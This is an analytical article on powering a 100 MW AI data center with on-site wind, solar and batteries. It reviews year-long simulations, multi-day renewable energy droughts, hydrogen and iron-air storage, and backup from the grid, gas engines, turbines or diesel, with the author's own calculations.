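Irion and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin simulated a full year for many combinations of wind, solar and storage. They used Vessim for the energy balance and the System Advisor Model, from the U.S. National Renewable Energy Laboratory, to convert weather records into solar and wind output. Their battery model includes losses and limits on charging and discharging rates. For demand, they used power measurements from Perlmutter, a scientific supercomputer in Berkeley, California, which drew an average of 1.62 MW. They simulated this load in Berkeley and in Houston, Texas, and estimated emissions by multiplying grid purchases by the average carbon intensity of each region's grid.

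At each site, Irion and colleagues tested 0 to 10 turbines of 3 MW each, 0 to 40 MW of solar in 4 MW steps, and 0 to 60 MWh of battery storage in 7.5 MWh steps. Running all 11 × 11 × 9 = 1,089 combinations took more than 24 hours on parallel computers. They also tried a search algorithm that uses earlier results to pick promising designs. With 350 simulations, it found about 80% of the designs that offered the best trade-offs between operational and embodied emissions.

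The study includes five designs for each city. One has no microgrid, three have the lowest operational emissions under different limits on embodied emissions, and the fifth has the lowest operational emissions overall. The table's first six columns come from the study, and the last two are calculated from its figures using the average load of 1.62 MW.

| Site | Wind (MW) | Solar (MW) | Battery (MWh) | Coverage | Operational emissions (tons of CO2 a day) | Cut | Implied intensity of remaining power (g/kWh) |
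|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 15.54 | – | 400 |
| Houston | 12 | 0 | 7.5 | 71.07% | 5.88 | 62% | 523 |
| Houston | 9 | 8 | 22.5 | 91.79% | 1.90 | 88% | 595 |
| Houston | 12 | 12 | 52.5 | 99.11% | 0.24 | 98% | 694 |
| Houston | 30 | 40 | 60 | 100.00% | 0.02 | 99.9% | – |
| Berkeley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 9.33 | – | 240 |
| Berkeley | 3 | 4 | 22.5 | 60.11% | 4.65 | 50% | 300 |
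| Berkeley | 0 | 12 | 37.5 | 91.85% | 1.33 | 86% | 420 |
| Berkeley | 9 | 12 | 52.5 | 99.57% | 0.08 | 99% | 478 |
| Berkeley | 30 | 40 | 60 | 99.95% | 0.02 | 99.8% | – |

All eight microgrids cut emissions by at least 50%, and six cut them by more than 80%, but their equipment is large compared with the load. The Houston design with 71% coverage has more than seven times as much wind capacity as the computers' average demand. At the same proportions, a 100 MW data center would have about 740 MW of turbines and 460 MWh of storage.

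Berkeley's all-solar design would scale up to about 740 MW of panels and 2,300 MWh of storage. That is twice the panels and 65% more storage than in the sunny-day example, but it would meet 92% of the load over the year, compared with 95% on the sunny day. The extra panels and storage are for winter and cloudy weather.

The study also reports battery cycles, which give an estimate of how much of the electricity passed through storage. In the all-solar design, the battery went through 206 cycles. If each was a full 37.5 MWh, the battery delivered about 7,700 MWh, or 54% of the year's demand. The panels would have supplied another 38% directly, the same share as on the sunny day with a gradual sunrise and sunset. In Houston's wind-only design, the battery supplied only about 8% of demand because the turbines ran day and night.

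The Houston design uses both wind and solar and reaches 92% coverage, the same as Berkeley's all-solar design, but its battery is 40% smaller. This is probably partly because wind and solar complement each other, but the two cities also have different weather. A fairer test would compare wind alone, solar alone and a mix of the two at one site with the same battery, but none of the published designs allow that.

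### Why the cuts are smaller than the coverage

The study's definition of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Irion and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of demand "directly met" by on-site solar and wind, which would leave out electricity from the battery, but they give this definition for a separate analysis without batteries. The figures in the table must include battery electricity, since solar panels alone could not directly meet 92% of a load that runs all night.

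The remaining explanation is that the power still drawn from the grid was dirtier than the baseline. Irion and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their figures if coverage and emissions refer to the same electricity. For the Houston design with 71% coverage, the implied intensity of that grid power is 523 g/kWh, compared with 400 g/kWh without a microgrid.

This explanation is convincing for Berkeley. California has a great deal of solar power, so panels at a data center produce most when the grid is already clean, and the site buys more of its power after dark, when gas plants supply more of the electricity. *Grid-Interactive Operation of Solar-Integrated Data Centers* (2026) reports the same effect in a separate year-long simulation on California's grid. On-site solar lowered the data center's total emissions but could raise the average carbon intensity of the power it still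 bought. Exporting some of the solar power and storing some in a battery for later hours partly offset this increase.

For Houston, the explanation is weaker. Wind supplied about 23% of the electricity on Texas's main grid in the first nine months of 2025, according to EIA's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand with solar, wind, and batteries* (2025). If gas plants emitting 380 to 550 g/kWh replaced all of that wind power, the grid's average emissions would rise from 400 to between 490 and 530 g/kWh. To reach 523, the data center would have to buy nearly all its power in hours when the state's turbines were producing almost no electricity.

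The simulation may not match calm days at the site with calm days on the grid. The wind records come from a database that originally covered 2007 to 2013, while the carbon intensity figures are for 2024. A real calm day would slow the site's turbines and many of the grid's at once, but in the simulation these slowdowns would coincide only by chance. Regular daily and seasonal patterns would still line up. The daily pattern would tend to make the purchased power cleaner, because wind in much of Texas is weakest around midday, when solar power peaks. In summer 2025, gas supplied 37% of the grid's electricity at midday, down from 50% two years earlier.

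The largest Houston design has another inconsistency. Its coverage is 100.00%, so it buys at most about 2 kWh a day, allowing for rounding, yet it still emits 0.02 tons, or 20 kilograms. That would be about 10,000 g/kWh, more than ten times the intensity of a coal plant, so coverage and emissions in this row evidently don't refer to exactly the same electricity. Subtracting 0.02 tons from the 71% design would lower its implied intensity only from 523 to 521 g/kWh, but a mismatch that grows with the amount of power purchased could explain part of the difference in the smaller designs.

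The study's implied baseline of 400 g/kWh looks reasonable. EIA's *Texas Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) gives 823 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour, or 373 g/kWh, which is 7% lower. Irion and colleagues took their figures from Electricity Maps, which publishes one version for direct emissions and another for emissions over each power plant's whole life, according to its *New datasets* (2025). The life-cycle version would give somewhat higher numbers for both the baseline and the remaining power.

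If the remaining power were no dirtier than the baseline, emissions would fall by 71% in Houston and 60% in Berkeley. The study's 62% and 50% are therefore best read as the lower ends of ranges about ten percentage points wide. A real site would probably fall within those ranges, since the weather that stops its turbines also stops some of the grid's.

Another Vessim simulation appears to show almost no gap because its solar share includes power that the panels exported around midday, which renewable coverage leaves out. *Quantifying the Energy Consumption and Carbon Emissions of LLM Inference via Simulations* (Özcan, Wiesner and colleagues, 2025) simulates an AI model answering 400,000 requests in northern California, with 600 watts of solar panels and a 100 watt-hour battery. It reports a carbon offset of 69.2% and a solar share of 70.3%, which is the panels' total output of 4.15 kWh divided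 by the total demand of 5.90 kWh. The battery could hold less than 2% of that demand, so it could have carried little of the midday surplus into the night.

### Smaller gains from each addition

In Houston, expanding from 17 MW of wind and solar with a 22.5 MWh battery to 24 MW with 52.5 MWh raises coverage from 92% to 99%. Expanding further to 70 MW and 60 MWh adds less than one percentage point. Irion and colleagues also found that coverage rose more slowly as they added turbines and panels when they ran Houston without batteries.

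Each addition of wind or solar tends to help less than the one before, because the first few turbines or panels can already supply the computers in ordinary windy or sunny hours. Most of the extra power comes in hours that are already covered, and only a little comes when it is needed. Batteries have a similar limit. A small battery fills and empties almost every day, while the last unit added to a large one may be useful only in a few bad weeks. In the three Houston designs with up to 24 MW of wind and solar, battery cycles fall from 153 to 129 and then 71 as the battery grows.

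Batteries can also go underused when there is too little surplus power to fill them. Berkeley's smallest design has 22.5 MWh of storage but only 7 MW of wind and solar, and its battery went through 82 cycles. The all-solar design has a larger battery, but it went through 206 cycles because the 12 MW of panels regularly produced more than the computers could use.

If the implied intensities are right, emissions cuts shrink more slowly than gains in coverage. In Houston, the first 71 percentage points of coverage cut emissions by 62%, or about 0.9 points for each point of coverage. The next 21 points cut emissions by another 26 percentage points, or about 1.2 for each. This would mean that grid power is dirtiest during the hours that are hardest to cover.

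Ember modeled a system without wind, with 600 MW of solar panels and 1,700 MWh of batteries for every 100 MW of demand. In sunny Las Vegas, it would deliver full power in 97% of the hours of the year, with only 100 MW more panels than an average day requires. In cloudier Birmingham, England, the same equipment would do so in 62% of hours. These figures measure uptime, but coverage also counts partial supply, so it would be higher in both cities.

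A system large enough to meet demand in weeks with little sun or wind produces far more power than the computers need in sunny or windy weeks. At a capacity factor of 20% to 25%, the Berkeley all-solar design would produce about 1.5 to 1.9 times the computers' annual demand and would have to export or discard between a third and a half of its output. At capacity factors of 25% for solar and 35% for wind, the largest design would average about 20 MW, twelve times the load.

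Irion and colleagues' sites can send surplus power to the grid, but doing so doesn't lower their emissions in the study, which counts only emissions from purchased electricity. An islanded site would have to curtail the surplus. Curtailment doesn't add to operational emissions, but the owner has still paid for equipment, and caused embodied emissions, to generate power that nobody uses. A site with flexible computing could use some of the surplus by running extra jobs on sunny afternoons, but not if a training run already keeps every chip busy.

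### How far the results apply to a large AI site

The simulated load is about one-sixtieth the size of a 100 MW data center, but the percentages would be the same at that size if demand, panels, turbines and batteries all grew in proportion and the weather stayed the same. A large wind farm may do slightly better, because it covers a wider area and gusts and lulls don't reach every turbine at once. Finding enough land and getting the power to the computers would be much harder, but those problems are separate from the hourly balance.

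The pattern of demand may matter more. Perlmutter runs many scientific jobs, and its power use rises and falls with them. A long AI training run is steadier, and its power use won't fall on calm nights unless the operator pauses it. Sun and wind could cover a larger or smaller share of a training run's demand than of Perlmutter's, depending on whether Perlmutter's busy hours happened to be sunny or windy.

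The study also covers only one simulated year, with new equipment. Newkirk and colleagues assume that solar panels lose 1% of their output in the first year and 0.55% of the original output in each later year. After 20 years, the 360 MW of panels in the sunny-day example would produce about 11% less. Even when new, they would produce only slightly more than the data center uses that day, so coverage on the same sunny day would fall from 95% to about 85%, even if the battery could still store all the surplus. A designer who wants the original coverage throughout the system's life has to install extra panels at the start or add some later.

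In both cities, the grid always supplies whatever the microgrid can't, instantly and in any amount. At 92% coverage, the data center buys only 8% of its yearly electricity from the grid, but it may need a grid connection almost as large as it would without the microgrid. On a dark, calm night with an empty battery, a 100 MW data center draws all 100 MW from the grid.

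## How weather and seasons limit solar, wind and batteries

A 1,400 MWh battery powers the 100 MW data center through the night if the next day is sunny. The data center needs far more storage to get through several dark days in a row. Solar and wind output varies between day and night, over several days, with the seasons, and from year to year. The table gives an example of each, in round numbers, for solar panels that produce about as much electricity in an average year as the computers use.

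| Variation | Example | Energy missing (MWh) | How often | Can lithium batteries bridge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 14 hours without sun | 1,400 | Every night | Yes |
| Several-day spell | Five days at 30% of normal output | 8,400 | A few times a year | Partly, with extra panels |
| Season | 90 winter days at half the average output | 108,000 | Once a year | No |
| Year to year | A year with 5% less sun | 44,000 | Some years | No |

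The cost of a lithium battery depends mainly on how much energy it can hold, so it pays off only if the owner uses that capacity often. Newkirk and colleagues assume prices for a DC-coupled system that come to about $280 per kilowatt-hour of storage, in 2022 dollars, and they replace the battery after 13 years. Over that time, each kilowatt-hour of capacity delivers about 4,700 kWh at 6 cents each before interest if the battery fills and empties every night, but only 13 kWh at more than $21 each if it does so once a year. Extra panels are a much cheaper way to deal with a dull winter or a dull year. Doubling the panels would close the winter gap in the table, and about 5% more would make up for the dull year.

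### Five cloudy days

The 360 MW of panels in the sunny-day example, at a capacity factor of 28%, produce slightly more than the 2,400 MWh that the computers use in a day. On cloudy days, at 30% of normal output, they produce 726 MWh. The site is then 1,674 MWh short each day and about 8,400 MWh short after five days, six times what a one-night battery holds. An 8,400 MWh battery could cover that shortfall only if it were full on the first cloudy morning. If it had just supplied the computers overnight, it would need another 1,400 MWh of capacity.

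Output can fall this low even in sunny regions. Wilczak, Akish and colleagues (2024) reconstructed daily solar and wind output from 1959 to 2022 in *A multi-decadal analysis of U.S. and Canadian wind and solar energy droughts*. In the U.S. Southwest, solar had a capacity factor of 9.9% over its worst ten days, about a third of the 28% in the example, and 2.9% on its worst single day. These figures assume fixed panels and are averages for the whole region. A single site can do worse.

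Getting through a cloudy week takes extra panels as well as a bigger battery. On a normal day the existing panels produce only 19 MWh more than the computers use, which is less than the battery loses, so a large battery would never refill after a cloudy week. Extra panels allow it to refill and also produce more on the cloudy days. The table is based on the assumptions that the battery loses 10% of the energy it stores and that on normal days it takes in only enough for the next night.

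| Panels (MW) | Output on a normal day (MWh) | Output on a cloudy day (MWh) | Shortfall over five cloudy days (MWh) | Share of normal-day output discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 2,419 | 726 | 8,400 | 0% |
| 720 | 4,838 | 1,452 | 5,000 | 47% |
| 1,080 | 7,258 | 2,177 | 1,700 | 65% |
| 1,270 | 8,534 | 2,560 | 0 | 70% |

With 1,270 MW of panels, the one-night battery is enough even in the cloudy spell, but the site discards 70% of its output on every normal day. At Newkirk and colleagues' prices, the additional 910 MW of panels would cost about $820 million, compared with about $2.3 billion for lithium batteries to store the missing 8,400 MWh.

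The spell's effect depends on whether the site has another source of power. With a grid connection, one such spell a year lowers renewable coverage by about one percentage point, because the 8,400 MWh shortfall is 1% of the data center's yearly consumption. An islanded site without a generator would have to shut down most of its chips. The spell lasts 120 hours, but 99% uptime allows only 88 hours a year below full power.

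### Cost follows the worst days

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the cost of getting through such weather across the continental United States. They divided the country into 4,317 hexagons and designed an off-grid solar and battery system at the center of each to power the same 100,000-chip training load. The panels track the sun, and the batteries return 90% of the energy they take in.

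For each site, an algorithm searched for the cheapest combination of panels and batteries that could deliver full power in 99% of hours. It tried solar capacities of roughly 1 to 15 times the facility's load and battery power ratings of 1 to 10 times the load. Each design had to meet the 99% target when new, just before and after the battery replacement in year 13, and with worn panels in year 25.

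The study compares designs by levelized cost, the lifetime cost of a power system divided by the electricity it delivers, both discounted to present value. For all-DC systems, this ranges from $0.15/kWh in the most reliably sunny places to $1.10/kWh on Washington State's rainy Olympic Peninsula. The worst five-day spell predicts the cost far better than yearly sunshine does. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California both average about 5 kWh of sunlight per square meter a day over the year, but power costs $0.21/kWh at the Colorado site and $0.61/kWh at the California site.

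The five-day example shows why the depth of a low-output spell can matter so much. If output fell to 10% of normal instead of 30%, a site with a one-night battery would need 3,800 MW of panels instead of 1,270 MW. The extra panels would cost about $3.1 billion, almost four times as much as before. Adding batteries instead would cost about $3 billion. Yearly sunshine would hardly change, since five days are a small part of the year.

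Some of the difference between the two sites may be due to chance. Newkirk and colleagues use one year of weather per location, and note that neighboring places with similar climates can have different results if their weather files contain different cloudy spells. The pattern across thousands of locations is therefore stronger evidence than the difference between any two.

The designs are also sized for the worst days. One candidate in southern California has 447 MW of panels and 264 MW of four-hour batteries for 50,000 chips. Scaled to an average load of 100 MW, it would have roughly 890 MW of panels and 2,100 MWh of storage, or 2.5 times the panels and 1.5 times the storage of the sunny-day example. At the reference site in Albuquerque, peak solar output is about eight times the load. In a typical summer week, the battery fills within the first hours of sun and the site discards most of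 the midday output.

Panels and batteries can partly replace each other. When Newkirk and colleagues repeated the search at 14 sites, panel and battery capacities typically varied by 5% to 7%, while the cost varied by about 1%. A developer short of either land or batteries can therefore adjust the mix slightly with little effect on cost.

### Each additional nine

Raising uptime from 90% to 99% means supplying full power for another 788 hours a year. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 79 hours, but they come deep in the worst spells of low sun or wind. Newkirk and colleagues find that each additional nine of uptime takes a disproportionate share of the investment in a solar microgrid. Gas plants have less of this problem because a plant built to run around the clock already has most of the capacity it needs.

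Whether higher uptime is worth buying depends on the value of the computing. The study values an hour on one chip at $2.40, the market rental price, and each chip uses about 1 kWh in that hour, including cooling. Raising uptime from 90% to 99% is therefore worth about 22 cents per kilowatt-hour the site uses, close to the 20 cents that Newkirk and colleagues report. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth only about 2 cents.

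They compared these values with the cost of the equipment in each U.S. climate zone. Going from 90% to 99% was worthwhile everywhere except Seattle, but going to 99.9% was not worthwhile anywhere based on the value of computing alone. A company that values its training runs well above the rental price might decide differently. A customer-facing service might also need more than 99%, since an outage can cost it more than the lost chip time.

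An islanded site could still run most of its chips in many of the hours that count as failures, so it can be more useful than its uptime implies. The computers in the simulation also can't respond to forecasts of bad weather, so Newkirk and colleagues regard their uptime figures as conservative.

### Typical years and bad years

Their main results use a *typical meteorological year*, an artificial year that combines a typical January, a typical February and so on, each chosen from decades of records. It represents average conditions well but tends to leave out the worst cloudy spells.

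Newkirk and colleagues redesigned the system for each real year from 2010 to 2023 at 28 sites. The cost estimated from a typical weather year was a median of 4.5% below the average across real years. Costs in most real years were close to the typical-year estimate, but in a few they were more than $0.20/kWh higher. The typical year was still a better guide to average cost than a random real year, which was off by about 11.5%.

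The 4.5% compares a design for the typical year with the average of designs each built for one known year of weather, so it doesn't measure the extra cost of making a system safe in every year. An owner has to build before knowing the weather, and a system sized for an average year can miss its uptime target in a bad one. Newkirk and colleagues advise designers of critical sites to use the worst spells in the local weather record.

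Even 14 years of weather data may be too few for sizing storage. Wilczak and colleagues estimate that output from an equal mix of wind and solar across the whole continental United States falls to about 75% of average for 10 to 15 days once every four years, and to about 60% once every 65 years. Storage sized for the 25% shortfall would be more than a third too small for the 40% shortfall.

Periods of low wind and solar output can also cross the end of the calendar year. Kittel and Schill (2024), in *Multi-threshold time series analysis enables characterization of variable renewable energy droughts*, studied 38 years of European weather and found that the most extreme event ran from late 1996 into 1997. A simulation that starts on January 1 with a well-charged battery would miss the December part of such an event. Coverage at the simulated Houston and Berkeley sites could also differ by several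 percentage points in another year.

### When both wind and sun are low

Newkirk and colleagues leave wind to future work. They note that the upper Midwest has plenty of wind but little winter sun, so a system with both wind and solar could be much cheaper there than the solar systems they modeled. The benefit of adding wind depends on how often calm and cloudy weather coincide.

Germans call a period of little wind and sun a *Dunkelflaute*, or "dark lull", and engineers also call it a renewable energy drought. Definitions vary. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (2025) looks for periods when wind and solar together produce less than 6% of their maximum output. Kittel and Schill use many thresholds, from 10% to 100% of long-run average output, because the length of a drought depends heavily on the threshold.

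With a drought threshold of 75% of average output, Germany's longest solar drought lasted 291 days and its longest onshore wind drought 303 days. The longest drought for a mix of solar, onshore wind and offshore wind was 106 days. The mix has shorter droughts because solar output is highest in summer and wind output in winter. Averaged over all countries and thresholds, the longest drought for the mix was 64% shorter than for solar alone and 52% shorter than for onshore wind alone.

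During a long drought, wind and solar output falls but doesn't stop. Germany's worst drought, by a measure that combines length and depth, lasted 109 days in the winter of 1995/96, and output averaged 37% of normal. The following winter included a 17-day spell at about 27%. If output fell that far at a 100 MW data center with enough wind and solar to match its yearly use, the site would be about 30,000 MWh short over the 17 days, or 21 times the capacity of a one-night battery.

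The worst drought also varies greatly from year to year. In 2018, the longest German drought at the same 75% threshold lasted 22 days. A microgrid sized using 2018 weather data would have been far too small for the winter of 1996.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory modeled how the US wind and solar plants that existed in 2020 would have performed under 40 years of hourly weather. They found that energy droughts, when both wind and solar output are low, can occur in any season (PNNL, 2023). *New Study Track Wind and Solar Energy Droughts*, a summary by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities, reports that these droughts could last up to a week in some regions. They usually last hours in Texas and the Northwest, and more often days in California, Colorado, Kansas and Utah. Different definitions of drought probably explain much of the gap between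 a week in the United States and months in Germany.

Wilczak and colleagues choose a duration and find the lowest output over any period of that length, instead of using thresholds. This makes their results easier to use for sizing a battery. The table applies their figures for New York State to a data center with an average load of 100 MW. Wind and solar each supply half of the output, and in an average year they generate as much electricity as the data center uses. The last column shows the results with twice as much wind and solar equipment. The shortfalls don't include battery losses.

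| Worst period in 64 years | Output compared with the long-term average | Shortfall (MWh) | Shortfall with twice the equipment (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12% | 2,100 | 1,800 |
| 10 days | 35% | 15,600 | 7,200 |
| 30 days | 60% | 28,800 | 0 |

Doubling the equipment removes the 30-day shortfall and more than halves the 10-day one, but has little effect on the worst day's. A lithium battery somewhat larger than the one-night size could cover that day. The 10-day period would still need a battery five times the one-night size, or about 30 of Newkirk and colleagues' 240 MWh blocks.

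These are averages over a whole state, but a microgrid has all its equipment in one place. On its worst day, the mix still yields 40% of average output across the continental United States, compared with 12% in New York. Wind and solar droughts become more intense as the area shrinks, according to a 2026 presentation from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a nonprofit that works on renewable grids. Relying on only wind or only solar in a small region requires "significant overbuilding" if there is no multi-day storage or long-distance transmission (ESIG, 2026).

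### Where wind would help most

Over most of the United States, wind tends to be a little stronger when solar is weaker. In the Southwest, however, both rise from January to April and fall from April to July. Wind therefore probably adds less there, where solar microgrids are cheapest, than in New York or the upper Midwest. In New York, an equal mix of solar and wind produces about 20% more than average in spring and about 10% less in late summer and early winter. A modest amount of extra equipment could make up for that seasonal dip, so the main problem would be periods of low output lasting several days.

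Choosing a windy region can matter more than spreading turbines over a large area. In Texas and the Great Plains, the worst ten days for wind in 64 years had an average capacity factor of 21.5%, compared with 13.3% for the worst ten days across the whole country. At 21.5%, 500 MW of turbines would produce 107 MW, enough for the data center without any solar. On the worst single day, when the capacity factor was 10.4%, they would produce 52 MW. A single wind farm's output would fall lower than the region's, but these figures suggest wind could greatly reduce the storage needed on the Plains.

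Summer wind lulls matter more for a data center than for a national grid, because a data center's demand is steady all year. Kittel and Schill find that the most severe droughts in Sweden, Poland and the United Kingdom occur in summer, when the wind is weak. Those countries use less electricity then, so their winter droughts put more strain on storage. When they assumed constant demand all year, the most severe drought determined the storage need in every country. The designer of a wind-heavy microgrid in northern Europe therefore has to plan for summer droughts as well as winter ones.

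Past weather may not be a reliable guide to conditions over a system's 25-year life. *Intensifying Renewable Energy Droughts in the Western U.S.* (Bracken, Voisin and colleagues, 2025) repeated 40 years of weather with added warming from a high-emissions scenario. The severity of energy droughts became more variable, which makes it harder to choose the size of storage. Droughts also became more severe overall, but mainly because the study's future grid has far more wind and solar capacity to lose, which doesn't apply to a microgrid of fixed size.

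### Storage for days and weeks

Long-duration storage needs to hold a lot of energy cheaply, even if the equipment for charging and discharging costs more. Kittel, Roth and Schill (2024) explain in *Long-duration electricity storage needs for coping with Dunkelflaute events in Europe* that batteries provide power cheaply but are expensive per unit of energy stored, while hydrogen needs expensive machinery to make the gas and turn it back into electricity but costs little to store in larger amounts.

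An electrolyzer uses surplus electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The site stores the hydrogen, for example in an underground salt cavern, and later converts it back into electricity with a fuel cell or turbine. If the electrolyzer is 70% efficient and the fuel cell 50%, both typical values, the site recovers about 35% of the electricity, before counting the energy used to compress the hydrogen.

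Using hydrogen to fill the five-day gap of 8,400 MWh would take about 24,000 MWh of surplus electricity, compared with 9,300 MWh for a lithium battery. With 720 MW of panels, the site discards nearly 2,300 MWh on a normal day, so it could collect enough in 10 or 11 sunny days if the electrolyzer could use all of it. The low efficiency matters little for storage used a few times a year, because the panels produce the surplus anyway. Hydrogen would be a poor choice for nightly use, because it would need 4,000 MWh to supply 1,400 MWh, while a battery would need about 1,600 MWh.

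Kittel and colleagues modeled a fully renewable European power system with 35 different years of weather. When countries could not exchange electricity or hydrogen, the cheapest system had long-duration storage equal to 4.7% of yearly demand in the median year and 7.6% in the worst. For a 100 MW data center, the same percentages of yearly consumption would be about 41,000 and 67,000 MWh. These figures are only a rough guide because European demand peaks in winter and some countries have large hydropower reservoirs. At Newkirk and colleagues' prices, 67,000 MWh of lithium batteries would cost almost $19 billion. It would make more sense to buy more panels or another type of storage well before reaching that size.

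*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) estimates that a 1,000 MW off-grid data center running on solar and batteries would save $1.1 billion a year by adding hydrogen stored in salt caverns, compared with using batteries as the only storage. At full load, that is about 12.6 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses. The saving is plausible because the hydrogen replaces batteries that would otherwise stay full for most of the year.

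Batteries alone are an expensive alternative, however. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes supplying 10% of the electricity from natural gas to avoid buying batteries for rare spells of poor sun. Hydrogen would probably save much less money compared with that design than compared with batteries alone, although it would avoid the gas emissions. It also requires suitable salt deposits near the site. The hydrogen paper describes data centers as a possible early market for electrolyzers and fuel cells, so developers can't yet count on buying such a system as a standard product.

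Iron-air batteries are closer to use at data centers. They release electricity as iron rusts and store it by turning the rust back into iron. Their materials are cheap, but they lose roughly half or more of the energy in a full cycle, so they too suit occasional use better than nightly use. In 2026, the AI infrastructure company Crusoe agreed to buy 12,000 MWh of 100-hour iron-air batteries from the manufacturer Form Energy, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. A 100-hour battery of that size can deliver 120 MW. It could run the 100 MW data center for five days without sun, or cover the 8,400 MWh shortfall with 3,600 MWh left over.

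Latitude Media gives no price for the order, so its cost can't be compared with lithium at $280 per kilowatt-hour. Form Energy expected its first meaningful revenue in 2026 and is preparing a second-generation battery that should be cheaper and easier to mass-produce. Crusoe's batteries are due to start operating in 2027, and the company plans to use them when the grid is short of power. For now, it relies on gas turbines for its largest sites.

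## What supplies the remaining hours: the grid, gas or paused computing

At 90% renewable coverage, the 100 MW data center is 87,600 MWh short each year. It can buy that electricity from the grid, generate it from gas or diesel, or slow its computers until the weather improves. The table compares yearly emissions when one option covers the whole shortfall. Without a microgrid, the data center would cause about 307,000 tons of CO2 a year on a grid that averages 350 g/kWh.

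| Source of the remaining power | Intensity (g/kWh) | Tons of CO2 a year at 44% coverage | Tons of CO2 a year at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (paused computing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | 380 | 186,000 | 33,000 |
| Gas engines | 450 | 221,000 | 39,000 |
| Grid, in hours with little sun or wind | 455 | 223,000 | 40,000 |
| Simple gas turbines | 550 | 270,000 | 48,000 |
| Diesel generators | 700 | 343,000 | 61,000 |

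The grid figure is the 350 g/kWh average multiplied by 1.3, the ratio that Irion and colleagues' results imply for Houston. If that ratio held here, grid power in those hours would be about as carbon-intensive as power from an efficient on-site gas engine. The diesel figure is based on typical values of 265 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat and 38% efficiency.

The choice of backup source matters most at low coverage. Replacing simple-cycle turbines with a combined-cycle plant cuts emissions by 83,000 tons a year at 44% coverage but only 15,000 at 90%.

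### Buying from the grid only when needed

The data center may still need the full 100 MW from the grid on a calm night, so the utility has to keep power plants and lines ready for a customer that seldom uses them. Nearby microgrids share the same weather, so ten of this size could need 1,000 MW in the same hour.

Utilities often recover the cost of standing ready to supply backup power through standby charges. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) includes these charges when comparing on-site power with the grid. In that comparison, a combined-cycle plant generates power at $47/MWh, but complete site energy costs about $114/MWh.

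Grid planners usually treat a data center as a *firm* load, which they must be able to supply at full power in every hour. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the wait for connections to this practice. Under a *non-firm* agreement, the utility may reduce the site's supply when the grid is short of power, so it can postpone some upgrades and connect the site sooner. Some U.S. grid operators revised their rules for non-firm service after a December 2025 order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) also recommends flexible connections, combined with generation or storage supplied by the developer, as a faster way to get grid power.

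Data centers in PJM's territory must either bring their own new supply or be the first to lose power in a shortage, according to *Unlocking Storage Is the Solution to Data Center Strain*, from the U.S. environmental group NRDC.

If the utility asks a data center to disconnect from the grid on a hot afternoon, a solar microgrid can easily power the site, because its panels are producing and its battery is filling. On a cold, still night, the battery may be empty, and the data center then needs a generator or has to slow its computers.

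Many existing data centers would start their diesel generators. Federal regulators want to let large customers run their own backup at times of peak stress, but Good Power's *The Better Backup Plan for America's Power Grid* objects to relying on diesel. The added CO2 is small if the generators run for few hours. Running a 100 MW data center on diesel for 200 hours a year takes 20,000 MWh and emits 14,000 tons of CO2, compared with 7,000 tons for the same electricity from a 350 g/kWh grid. The extra 7,000 tons would add about 2% to the yearly emissions of a data center without a microgrid, but would be a sizable share of the remaining emissions at a site with 90% coverage.

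### Batteries on the grid side

Burnand and Hitchcock argue in *The Storage Solution* (2026), an October report from Georgetown and Duke universities, that batteries could provide much of this backup. Batteries add capacity quickly without new power plants or transmission lines, and let a data center reduce its demand at peak times. They can also power an islanded site during an outage without exhaust fumes. Burnand and Hitchcock cite an estimate that more data centers could raise U.S. power sector emissions in 2030 by as much as 28%.

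Their recommendations are for state governments. They suggest special rates for large customers that bring new clean energy where one utility owns both the power plants and the wires. Where different companies own them, they suggest ambitious storage targets and buying batteries in steps as large loads connect. *The Storage Solution*, Georgetown Climate Center's summary of the report, quotes them calling ten-gigawatt data centers with their own gas supply "a design choice, not an inevitability."

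Whether a battery lowers emissions depends on when it charges. If 10% of the energy is lost in storage, power that emits 350 g/kWh when stored emits 389 g/kWh by the time it is used, a little over half the intensity of diesel. Replacing grid power at 455 g/kWh with this stored power saves only 66 g/kWh. A battery that charges on coal power at night to avoid gas power in the evening would raise emissions.

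These batteries also have to be large to replace a generator completely. A 400 MWh battery can power the 100 MW data center through a four-hour peak, and probably through most requests to disconnect, but it would leave almost all of the 8,400 MWh shortfall in the five-day cloudy spell uncovered.

### Engines, turbines and combined-cycle plants

A gas engine burns fuel in cylinders, as a truck engine does, and converts about 40% of the heat into electricity. Engines start within minutes and come in small units, so a site with ten 10 MW engines can meet a 30 MW shortfall by running three of them at full power, where they are most efficient.

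A single large turbine has to run well below its rating to do the same job, and it then burns more fuel per kilowatt-hour. If a 100 MW turbine converts 33% of its fuel's heat to electricity at full power but only 22% at 30 MW, its emissions rise from 550 to about 820 g of CO2 per kWh. Supplying 30 MW for ten hours then emits 246 tons.

The microgrid's battery can avoid most of this penalty. The controller can run the turbine at full power for a little over three hours, store the 70 MW that the computers don't need, and run them from the battery for the remaining seven hours. This cuts emissions by 28%, to about 178 tons, after accounting for battery losses.

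A combined-cycle plant has the lowest emissions intensity, but its steam section can take hours to warm up from cold. If the plant starts only for rare calm or cloudy spells, it may spend much of its running time on the gas turbine alone. The 380 g/kWh in the table is therefore a best case at 90% coverage. A combined-cycle plant suits a data center that burns gas around the clock, but such a site has little use for a large solar farm. Engines are probably better for a site that seldom needs gas.

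Frequent changes in output also damage some turbines. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries* reports that developers pair turbines with batteries for this reason, often to supply power until a grid connection is available. Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview said he had assumed batteries would be used to cut carbon, but they also make off-grid fossil power workable.

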